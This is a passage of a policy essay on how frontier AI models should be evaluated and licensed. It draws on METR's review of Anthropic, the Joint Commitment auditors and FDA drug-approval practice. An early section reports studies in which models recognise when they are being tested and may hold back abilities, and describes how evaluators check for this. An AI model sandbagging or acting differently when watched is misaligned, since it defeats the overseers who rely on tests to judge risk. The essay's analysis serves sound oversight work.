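METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, to explain the last figure. The result also depends on which of a company's models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when recent internal models were included. A regulator that sets a limit on an index should publish the method of analysis before the data arrive, as medical researchers do.

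Test questions also leak. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 new arithmetic problems in the style of a popular school-level benchmark. Several families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorized the old ones, although the strongest models' scores hardly dropped. In the specimen, the flaws are too recent to be in the training data. But an evaluator who tests a model on the developer's servers sends the developer the questions, so the developer must either switch off its logs for the test or run the model on the regulator's machines. The regulator should also retire each set of questions after a few months.

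Models that recognize a test are harder to deal with. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Frontier models are much more capable now, so they have probably caught up. According to the news aggregator PulseAugur, METR's March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 raised a concern that such awareness could weaken the evidence of good behavior.

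Evaluators can partly check whether a model is hiding its ability to write exploits. They briefly train a copy of the model on the 40 practice flaws and run the test again. A little training can bring out an ability the model was holding back but can't teach it much, so a large jump in its score suggests it was holding back. No comparable check exists for good behavior. Evaluators can build tests from records of real use, which a model is less likely to recognize as tests, and they can compare its conduct in tests with its conduct in service, much as the researchers in West Virginia did with Volkswagen's cars.

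### Four candidates for the work

The developer knows its model best, has the computing power and can start testing before training ends. But it also has the most to lose from a bad result, and the Boeing 737 MAX showed the risk of letting a company's own staff act for the regulator. A developer's results are still useful if someone else repeats a sample of the tests.

CAISI already tests frontier models, and government staff can see classified intelligence about attackers. Yet the June executive order gave it no role, and the Commerce Department declined to explain why, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Funding also limits CAISI. Congress provided up to $10 million in 2024 for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, and the specimen test alone would use most of a budget that size. Congress should require CAISI to report every year what it spends, how many testers it employs and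 how many models they tested. CAISI also answers to the Commerce Secretary, who signed the letter about Fable 5, so it should release its results to the public, the developer and the secretary at the same time.

Licensed private evaluators could add staff quickly, but there are few evaluators to license. METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks to study one kind of risk at one company. Studying four kinds of risk at six companies as thoroughly would take nearly 13 years of one person's work, and the industry would release three or four more frontier models during each eleven-week study. The evaluators' neutrality is also disputed. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. A detailed specification helps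 address doubts about neutrality because a sceptic can hire someone else to run the same test.

The fourth candidate is a private regulator, which would write rules as well as run tests. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers. Brokers pay for FINRA, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, must approve its rules. An AI version without a similar agency overseeing it would let three large companies set the conditions for smaller rivals to enter the market.

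*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that several private regulators compete. Government would authorize and oversee them, and developers could choose whether to join one. A developer that joined one and met its standards would get protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. Ball argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that competition would show which methods work. He adds that companies that share safety information directly with each other risk breaking antitrust law, so they need a go-between.

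The danger is that the private regulators compete to be lenient. Ball includes safeguards against this, but a developer would still pick the body that judges it. Others reject the bargain itself. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that strong legal liability is part of the only way to reduce AI's harms, and Ball's proposal would remove some of that liability. But the proposal protects developers from liability for customers' misuse, which would probably not cover a case like the class action OpenAI faces over an autonomous attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

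Competition seems useful for methods and prices but harmful for pass marks. To test exploit-writing, the regulator could set the specification and keep the questions, the developer could run the test, and CAISI could repeat a randomly chosen tenth of it. Licensed evaluators would do the jobs that no specification can fully describe, such as looking for jailbreaks and judging a written argument about loss of control.

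### What METR could see and what it could print

METR called its access to Anthropic unprecedented. From August to October 2026, its staff saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, read the company's forecasts, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could remove anything non-public from the published report. In return, METR could disclose any removals and whether any finding depended heavily on the removed material.

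Anthropic said that the redacted evidence, which included most of what METR found most informative, could speed up other developers. This is plausible, since methods for faster AI research would help its rivals. But Anthropic also had an interest in how the evidence looked, and readers can't tell which passages it cut for which reason. METR partly made up for the redactions with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation, wished for fewer redactions and supported a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

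METR criticized its host, Anthropic, over the early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. Brinsa reported that the private risk report expressed less confidence than the public one that the acceleration was below a factor of two. METR found this difference because it could compare the two versions, and no test of a model would have revealed it.

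All of this depended on Anthropic's consent. After an earlier review, METR conceded that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them. METR's estimate applied to well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out these qualifications when it summarized the conclusion as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier.

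### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI announced on 9 October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

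The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. A company needs to protect its secrets, even from well-meaning staff, but an evaluator learns little from employees who fear losing their jobs for answering frankly. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. It does not list private evaluators, so a conversation with METR may not have been protected even if it was about such a danger.

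A written access agreement would have narrowed the dispute. It would name the employees who may speak to the evaluator, the subjects they may discuss and the few secrets they must withhold. It would also bind the evaluator to confidentiality. An employee accused of breaking the agreement could ask the regulator to check the accusation against the text.

### Remedies for shopping, funding and access

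Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that created mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and could try another agency if they disliked the rating. An AI developer that hires its own evaluator can likewise try another if it dislikes the results.

The best evidence on how to stop this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory used to choose and pay its auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment there with 473 factories, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. For some factories, chosen at random, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid the auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met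 the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment tested the measures together, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

A rulebook could copy the package, and add access:

The regulator assigns an evaluator at random from the licensed evaluators that have done no other work for the developer in the past two years. It pays the evaluator at a published rate, from a fund to which all covered developers contribute. A second evaluator repeats one assessment in ten. The developer must give evaluators the same access to the model as its own testers have. The regulator receives the full report. The developer may ask the regulator to remove secrets from the public version, but not conclusions. The public version must state the subject of each removed passage and whether a conclusion depends on it.

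The last sentence is close to what METR negotiated. The main change is that the regulator, which has read everything, decides what to cut. Random assignment works poorly while only two or three bodies can do the job, so at first the repeated assessments will matter more. The fund also solves a funding problem for evaluators like METR, which have to rely on donations because they refuse developers' money to protect their independence.

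### What the Joint Commitment's auditors are to judge

The United States has started to bring in outside auditors without such rules. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the commitment's four layers. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and make sure they do not break into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses the same thing, and an independent board committee oversees it all.

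The commitment is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Duball pointed out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the commitment as a start.

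On 3 December, the companies met the administration's AI task force and set deadlines for what Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, called a nonbinding accord. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to hold the first meeting of the board committee. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

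The auditors are to judge whether each company's controls are "operating as intended", which means as the company intended, since the published text includes no outside standard. A company passes if it intends its classifier to stop half of all attacks and the classifier does so, while one that aims for 99.9% and achieves 99% fails. The auditors may also start work a month before the company has the internal standards they are supposed to check. An auditor could use that month to help write them, but would then be judging its own work. Because the pledge accepts either an auditor or an evaluator, a company could also meet it by hiring a firm that reads its procedures but never tests a model.

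Financial auditing offers a better example. American auditors judge a company's accounts against published accounting rules and its internal controls against a recognized framework. Since 2002, a dedicated body has also inspected the auditors themselves, and the law bars them from designing financial systems for the companies they audit. Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, used to chair the SEC, which oversees this system.

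Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, argued in Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work but needs the government's help. The most useful help at this point would be a standard for the auditors, which the task force could publish before they begin:

The auditor must judge the developer's controls against the regulator's published test specifications. If there are none, the auditor must use criteria that the developer published before the audit began, and must state whether meeting those criteria would keep the risk acceptably low. The auditor may not help write the criteria. It must repeat at least one of the developer's tests itself and publish its opinion within 60 days.

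## What drug approval shows: agreeing the evidence in advance and deciding by a deadline

Before a drug company starts its final trials, it has to write down what they will measure and what result will count as success. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves or rejects every new medicine, often comments on that plan beforehand and then aims to decide on the finished application by a known date. American AI developers have no similar arrangement for agreeing evidence in advance or getting a decision by a set date. The FDA meets its target dates very reliably, but several companies complained in 2025 and 2026 that it had not kept its earlier agreements about evidence.

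### From the first human trial to the pharmacy

Suppose a company has a compound that slows a brain disease in mice. The company sends the FDA its animal data and a plan for testing the compound in people, and it may begin the tests after 30 days unless the FDA objects. If the FDA objects and the company responds, the FDA aims to reply within another 30 days.

| Stage | What happens | Typical size or time |
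|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Volunteers take the drug so that doctors can find a safe dose | 20 to 100 people, several months |
| Phase 2 | Patients take it, and doctors look for side effects and early signs that it works | up to several hundred people, months to two years |
| End-of-phase-2 meeting | The company and the FDA discuss the design of the final trials | within 70 days of the request, with minutes 30 days later |
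| Phase 3 | Large trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment | 300 to 3,000 people, one to four years |
| Filing | The FDA checks that the application is complete | 60 days |
| Review | FDA staff reanalyze the data, inspect factories and sometimes consult outside advisers | 6 more months for priority drugs, 10 for others |
| After approval | The company reports side effects and runs any further studies the FDA demands | as long as it sells the drug |

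FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 lists the time limits for meetings, filing and review as targets for new types of drug. Only about one in ten drugs that enter phase 1 trials reaches the market. Each approval is for a specific disease, dose and group of patients, and the company may promote the drug only for that use.

### Agreeing what counts as success

In 1962, Congress first required proof that drugs work, after thalidomide, a sedative sold widely in Europe, had harmed about 10,000 babies in the womb. The law requires "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". This standard is broad, but decades of published guidance have made it fairly precise. In a typical well-controlled trial, researchers assign patients to the drug or a placebo at random, hide who got which, and name the main outcome they will measure, or *primary endpoint*, before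 they start.

Naming the endpoint early prevents a common kind of self-deception. Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking better than a placebo on any one measure. If its maker checks 20 unrelated measures and reports only the best, the chance of an apparent success is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their endpoints publicly, only two did. Better standard care may explain part of the fall, since it leaves a new drug less to improve on, but probably not all of it.

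The FDA traditionally asked for two successful trials. Suppose 100 drugs reach phase 3 and 60 of them work, and each trial has a 90% chance of passing a drug that works and a 2.5% chance of passing one that doesn't. The agency would approve 54 good drugs and one useless one if it required one trial, and about 49 good drugs and almost no useless ones if it required two. So the second trial would keep out about one useless drug and five good ones. The FDA now treats one trial plus supporting evidence as its default. The law firm Gibson Dunn warned in *One and Done* that the agency had not put this change in guidance or a formal rule, so it could reverse the policy at any time.

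A company that wants more certainty can ask for a *special protocol assessment*. The FDA has 45 days to say whether it accepts the trial's design, endpoints and statistical analysis. If it doesn't accept them, the company can revise the plan and wait up to 45 more days, ask for a meeting, or start the trial anyway, according to RAPS's *Final FDA Guidance Details Sponsor FDA Agreements*. By law, once the trial has begun, the FDA can abandon an agreement without the company's consent only if a substantial scientific issue has come up since then.

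That exception matters. In 2013 the FDA rescinded an agreement with the company Amarin, whose trial had met its goal of lowering blood fats called triglycerides. Trials of other drugs had meanwhile suggested that lowering them might not prevent heart attacks. The agency had a real scientific reason, and Amarin still lost the approval it had planned on. (A later trial found that its drug did prevent heart attacks.)

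### Fees, deadlines and rejection letters

FDA drug reviews often took more than two years before 1992, when Congress let the agency charge companies for them. In return, the FDA promised to meet performance targets, which it renegotiates with the industry every five years, according to American Action Forum's *Primer*. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million in fiscal 2025, whether or not the FDA approved the drug.

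The FDA aims to decide 90% of applications on time. For new types of drug filed in fiscal 2024, it reports deciding 38 of 40 priority applications and 27 of 29 standard ones by the deadline. Four standard reviews were still under way and within their time limit. The agency met all ten of its targets for reviews, but only 25 of 32 for procedural work such as meetings and written replies. If it misses a deadline, the drug is not automatically approved.

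A rejection also counts as a decision. Preliminary figures show that the FDA approved 76% of the priority applications and 68% of the standard ones in the first round. When the FDA rejects an application, it sends the company a *complete response letter* listing the problems. The company can fix them and resubmit, and the FDA aims to answer within two or six months, depending on how much of the resubmission is new.

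For decades the FDA kept these letters confidential, so investors and patients had only the company's account. Lurie and colleagues (2015), who worked at the agency, compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases. The releases matched only 14% of the FDA's statements. Seven letters reported more deaths among patients on the drug, but only one press release mentioned this. The agency began publishing the letters in 2025 but appears to have paused in November 2026 (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

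### Aducanumab

In March 2019 Biogen stopped two identical phase 3 trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. After more data came in, patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than patients on placebo, while those in the other trial had done no better than placebo. The FDA's clinical reviewers thought the drug worked, but its statisticians disagreed.

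In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the successful trial, taken alone, was strong evidence. One said yes, eight said no and two were uncertain. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, and three advisers resigned. It used *accelerated approval*, which lets the agency rely on a substitute measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, provided that the company confirms the benefit later. The substitute was a reduction in amyloid plaques, which are protein deposits in the brain. FDA staff had told the advisers that the agency was not using amyloid in this way, and had never asked them to vote on it.

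Medicare, which insures most older Americans, paid for aducanumab only within clinical trials. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial, whose results the FDA had not expected until 2030.

Lecanemab, a drug similar to aducanumab that also clears amyloid, slowed decline by 27% in a large trial, and the FDA gave it full approval in 2023. Amyloid may therefore have been a reasonable substitute measure, though lecanemab's success does not prove that aducanumab worked. The FDA's worse mistake was to settle on that measure after seeing the trial results.

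Substitute measures can also mislead even when everyone follows the rules. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats because they reasonably believed that irregular heartbeats caused deaths. In a later randomized trial, 7.7% of patients on two of the drugs died within about ten months, compared with 3.0% on placebo. Scores on exploit-writing benchmarks are also substitute measures, and nobody has yet checked how well they predict real attacks.

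### Agreements that changed with the leadership

The biotechnology company uniQure has a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder. Surgeons deliver the therapy directly into the brain. After three years, 12 patients who received the high dose had declined 75% less than similar untreated patients from an observational study. uniQure says the FDA agreed in November 2024 that this comparison could be the main evidence in an application for approval. In October 2025 the agency told uniQure that the comparison would not be enough, and it later recommended a new randomized trial with sham surgery.

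uniQure made the FDA's new position public in November 2025, and the dispute escalated in March 2026. According to AgencyIQ's *UniQure controversy, Prasad exit leave rare disease field wondering where FDA stands*, an unnamed senior official called the product a "failed therapy" and accused uniQure of lying about the earlier discussions. The official accepted the 75% figure but denied that the untreated patients were a fair comparison. uniQure called the official's comments incomplete or entirely wrong.

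By June, FDA commissioner Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, who ran the agency's center for vaccines and gene therapies, had both left, and the agency reversed itself again. Boggs reported in *Flexibility restored?* that it would now accept the three-year data. The agency has promised a decision by 1 May 2027, according to HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*.

The official had a point about the comparison. In September uniQure (2026) announced four-year results for the same 12 patients. Compared with an updated group of untreated patients, the therapy slowed decline by 44%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.144, meaning that a useless therapy would do at least this well about one time in seven). Compared with the earlier group, it slowed decline by 54%, with p = 0.041. Whether the therapy passes the usual 5% test therefore depends on the comparison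 group, which the two sides should have agreed on before anyone saw the data.

Moderna's dispute was shorter. On 3 February 2026 Prasad signed a letter refusing to review the company's new flu vaccine, although a trial with 40,000 people had found it more effective than a standard flu shot in adults of 50 and over. Prasad objected to the choice of comparison shot, but Moderna said the center had agreed to the study before it began, according to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Declines to Review Moderna’s mRNA-1010 Flu Vaccine Application Citing Comparator Concerns*. After about two weeks of criticism and a meeting with the company, the FDA accepted an amended application and set a target date of 5 August. It approved the vaccine on that day, ABC News' *FDA approves Moderna's mRNA seasonal flu vaccine* (2026) reported.

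Other companies have similar complaints. BioCentury's *With Replimune decision, FDA again appears to reverse course from prior advice* (July 2025) described Replimune's surprise at a rejection over issues that the FDA had not raised before. The FDA will issue a new decision in early 2027 on a rare-disease drug from Biohaven that it rejected under its earlier leaders, according to *Biohaven’s previously rejected rare disease drug to get fresh FDA review* (Alvarado, 2026).

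Not everyone thinks the reversals were wrong. Holly Fernandez Lynch, who teaches medical ethics at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in BioSpace's *FDA flexibility isn’t absent but evolving regulations come with growing pains* that the FDA must be free to say its earlier judgments were mistaken, because it has a duty not to approve drugs that don't work. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA cancer regulator, added that nobody can fully judge an outside comparison group until the review. Some companies also had good experiences, including one that got permission within 30 days to add a second disease to a running trial. The new leaders have not approved every drug. In November they rejected a lung cancer drug that had initially failed to extend survival (Gardner, 2026, *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug*).

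Still, the science of Huntington's disease is unlikely to have changed twice in eight months, whereas the officials did change and may change again. The FDA had an acting commissioner in December (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*) and more than 1,000 vacancies (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Yet during the upheaval of 2025 the agency met nearly all its deadlines for novel products (Silverman and Pham, 2026, *It's About Time*). A company could predict when the agency would give an answer much better than it could predict what evidence the agency would want.

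### Lives lost to delay and lives saved by caution

The deadlines let economists estimate the value of faster reviews. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, calculated that the speedup after 1992 saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, because patients got good drugs sooner. They estimated that at most 56,000 years were lost to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. They deliberately overestimated this loss by attributing every withdrawal to faster reviews and assuming that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. Even so, the net gain was at least 84,000 years.

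*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal, compared with drugs it approved at other times. The estimate is imprecise because there were few withdrawals (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8), and FDA staff disputed the data. Carpenter and other colleagues found the same pattern in a second study in 2012. If they are right, deadlines sometimes cut short the last and hardest discussions. Faster reviews can still save many lives overall, even if some rushed decisions cause deaths.

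Neither study assesses the trials themselves. In 2017 the FDA described 22 products that had looked promising in phase 2 and then failed in phase 3, 21 of them at least partly because they did not work. Without the final trials, patients would have taken those drugs, perhaps instead of better ones. But trials and approval do not catch every harmful drug. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004. Graham and colleagues (2005) estimate that in that time it caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

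In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) compared the harm from approving a useless drug with the harm from rejecting a good one. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, they would accept about a 25% chance of approving a useless drug, ten times the usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer they would accept less than 2%. An AI regulator should likewise set a separate confidence level for each listed danger, because a level that makes sense for online fraud will be too lax for biological weapons.

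### The argument over an "FDA for AI"

The Cato Institute dislikes the FDA's approval process and thinks it unsuitable for AI, but it argued that the White House has created a worse one. Officials evaluated models, blocked their release and then allowed it, and nobody outside knows why they judged the models too dangerous and later safe. The FDA must decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, its powers are defined by law, and companies can challenge its decisions, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private. Cato wants Congress to pass a law that covers only significant risks and limits the regulators' power.

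Cato says the established drug approval process guarantees due process and some predictability, but this is a little generous. uniQure would probably not call the process predictable, and it didn't prevent Moderna's dispute. The FDA also took about as long to reverse itself in that dispute (15 days) as the Commerce Department took to restore Fable 5 (18 days). But Moderna had a letter with reasons from the start, a right to a prompt meeting, and then a date for the final decision. By Anthropic's account, the letter about Fable 5 contained no specifics. Because the FDA put its objection to Moderna's trial in writing, outsiders could also read it and say why they thought it was wrong.

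Those who want mandatory vetting accept much of this criticism but draw the opposite conclusion. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), written for the think tank Third Way, argues that the government should review the most powerful models before release, as it does cars, medicines and nuclear technology, and block any that fail. Sexton answers the objection that this would give officials a veto by saying that they already have one, and that a law would at least make them use it evenly. Sexton asks, for example, whether officials would have treated a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same way as the one that took Fable 5 offline.

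Sexton concedes that agencies like the FDA can take years to act, sometimes decades, while AI companies release models every few months. Sexton also concedes that a regulator inside the executive branch is exposed to White House interference, under this administration or a later one. The proposed remedies include time limits on any decision to block a model, transparent evaluations, possibly licensed private auditors, and at least $100 million a year for CAISI, which now has $15 million.

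The two disagree less than they seem to about the need for a statute. They disagree about whether a developer should have to wait for permission. The drug evidence doesn't settle that, because the gains that Philipson and colleagues measured came from speeding up a mandatory review and don't show what abolishing it would do. The evidence does suggest that a mandatory review without money for reviewers would be slow, as drug reviews were before the fees.

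### What an AI regulator can borrow

Fixing the endpoint in advance carries over almost unchanged. With a signed protocol, everyone would have known beforehand whether GPT-5.6 Sol's benchmark score or its result on real browsers counted. A clause could read:

Before testing begins, the regulator and the developer must sign a protocol that names the model version, the main measure, the comparison, the analysis method and the result that counts as a pass. The protocol binds later officials. After testing begins, the regulator may change it only with the developer's consent, or after publishing new evidence that the test does not measure the listed danger. No unplanned analysis can turn a failure into a pass. If testers find a serious danger that the protocol does not cover, the regulator may act on it but must publish its reasons.

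The clause treats good and bad surprises differently, as drug regulators do. A company can't make up for a failed trial with a good result on a measure it hadn't planned to use, but the FDA can stop a trial over a side effect that nobody predicted.

Randomized trials also suit one kind of AI test, which compares novices who have a model's help with novices who don't. Drug statisticians can calculate how many people such a test needs. Suppose 10% of novices complete a laboratory task without the model. Testers need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%, but only about 30 to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 40%. A developer that tests 30 people in each group and finds no significant difference has therefore not ruled out that its model doubles the success rate. The protocol should state the smallest effect that would matter and require enough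 people to detect it.

At the 2026 pace of AI releases, a review deadline for frontier AI has to be much shorter than the FDA's. A standard FDA review takes about 12 months including the filing check, and the phase 3 trials before it take years.

A medicine is also a stable product with a defined use. The molecule sold in pharmacies is the same one tested in the trial. Even so, companies filed more than 3,200 manufacturing changes in fiscal 2024, each with a review target of four or six months. AI developers update models far more often, and their updates can change what a model does. Doctors do prescribe drugs for uses the FDA never approved, but those drugs still have an approved use, whereas a general-purpose model has none.

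Finally, the FDA requires proof that a drug works, because patients can't easily tell for themselves and a useless drug may keep them from a better one. Customers can usually tell whether a model writes good code, so an AI regulator doesn't need to require proof of benefit, which is what most phase 3 trials are for. It can focus on harm to people who never chose to use the model.

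## Writing the decision procedure: deadlines, reasons, appeals and emergency powers

A developer with a finished model and a signed test protocol still needs an official decision, and it has to know what to submit, how long officials may take, on what grounds they may refuse, and how they could later take the model off the market. OpenAI's customers had no such rules during the GPT-5.6 preview. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the list of about 20 approved organizations was secret, and nobody could apply to join it.

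### From filing to decision

The first part of a procedure could read as follows. The numbers of days are illustrations.

> The developer must file the final version of the model, the signed protocol, its own test results, a description of the safeguards, and a list of the groups that will get access. Within three days, the regulator must accept the filing or list everything that is missing. If it does neither, the filing counts as complete. The regulator must decide within 28 days of receiving a complete filing. It may extend this period once, by up to 14 days, if it publishes the reason. The deadline is paused while the regulator waits for the developer to answer a question. The regulator may refuse a release only if (a) the filing is false, (b) the model failed a test in the protocol, (c) the reviewer rejected the written argument about loss of control, (d) the developer has not explained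 a tripwire event, or (e) testers found a serious danger that the protocol does not cover. A refusal on ground (e) lapses after 30 days unless the regulator has published a test for the new danger.

The 28 days are based on how long the tests take. In the exploit-writing specimen, two testers each spend 80 hours, or two working weeks, improving the setup. The jailbreak teams can work at the same time. Running the model on all the flaws and holding the seven-day response drill take up the third week. That leaves one week for the regulator to write its findings and for the developer to correct mistakes. The extension is for cases where the exploit score is too close to the limit and the testers need another 400 flaws.

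A study like METR's, which took eleven weeks, can't fit into this period. It has to run on its own schedule, perhaps every six months, and the release review can use the latest results.

The completeness check prevents officials from rejecting a filing on day 27 over a missing document, and prevents developers from starting the review period before they have submitted all the evidence. Clause 4 matters more, because without it an official who is uneasy about a company could always ask for one more test. The last ground listed in clause 4 is the loosest, so that ground has an expiry date.

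### If the regulator misses the deadline

A deadline has little force until the law also settles what happens when it passes.

| After the deadline | Regulator's incentive | Developer's incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Release is allowed | Finish on time, or concentrate on the riskiest models. Officials can also let a favored model through by doing nothing | File when the regulator is busiest and answer questions slowly, unless the clock stops |
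| One extension | Take the extra time in every hard case | Plan for the longer period, and accept an extension to avoid a refusal |
| Release stays barred | Delay costs it nothing, and it can stop a model without giving a reason | File early and completely, and lobby. A small company may run out of money first |

An extension only postpones the choice between the other two. American merger review combines an extension with permission. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. They may then complete the deal unless officials have asked for more documents, which extends the wait. To stop the merger, the government normally has to persuade a court. Companies sometimes withdraw a filing and resubmit it to give officials another 30 days, hoping to avoid a longer investigation.

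For AI, the answer should depend on whether the developer can take the model back:

> 5. If the regulator has not decided by the last day, the developer may offer the model from its own servers, with the safeguards described in the filing, unless the model has already failed a test in the protocol. The developer may not publish the weights until the regulator decides.

Withdrawing a hosted model doesn't remove exploits that customers have already copied. That is tolerable for most cyber misuse, because software makers can usually fix the flaw, but much less so for instructions that would help someone start an epidemic. A legislature could reasonably keep the bar on release in place for models with unfinished biology tests, and give the developer an immediate right to ask a court to set a date for the decision.

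### Reasons, equal treatment and appeal

Secretary Lutnick's letter of 12 June gave no basis for the restrictions and threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic failed to comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Intelligence agencies may have had good reasons to keep some facts out of the letter, but they didn't need to withhold everything.

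> 6. The regulator must publish each decision with its reasons. It may put classified facts in an annex that the developer's cleared employees and anyone deciding an appeal may read. The public part must name the ground for the decision and any test the model failed.
>
> 7. Models with the same results must get the same decision. A developer may cite any earlier decision, and the regulator must follow it or explain the difference.
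>
> 8. The developer may appeal within ten days to three technical experts from outside the regulator. They must rule within 14 days and may order a new test. Either side may then go to court.

A court case about wind farms supports at least part of clause 6. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to sell wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. Two years later a federal appeals court ruled that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but did not require the government to share classified evidence. Clause 6 goes further because a developer often can't fix a jailbreak without seeing it.

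The government reportedly had no plans to extend controls like those on Fable 5 to other models with comparable cyber abilities, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Clause 7 would have required officials to state any relevant difference between the models. They may have known of one that would have made the decision easier to understand, but without one the decision would have been harder to defend.

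The expert panel is there because courts are slow. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 five months after Fable 5, and a lawsuit can easily last longer than that. A court is still the better place to decide whether officials stayed within the law.

### What American courts can review

Most federal agencies must follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a company ask a court to set aside an "arbitrary" or "capricious" decision. The agency must then show that it considered the relevant facts and had a rational basis for its choice. A court can also order an agency to act if it has delayed unreasonably. An agency that refuses an application must normally give at least a brief reason.

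Congress, however, exempted export controls, with narrow exceptions, from notice and comment, the act's rules on hearings and licenses, and its chapter on court review, as U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) shows. According to the National Academies, the export law of 1979 was the only major export-control statute to shield the Commerce Department in this way. ACUS, a federal advisory body on procedure, addressed the problem in *Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings* (1991).

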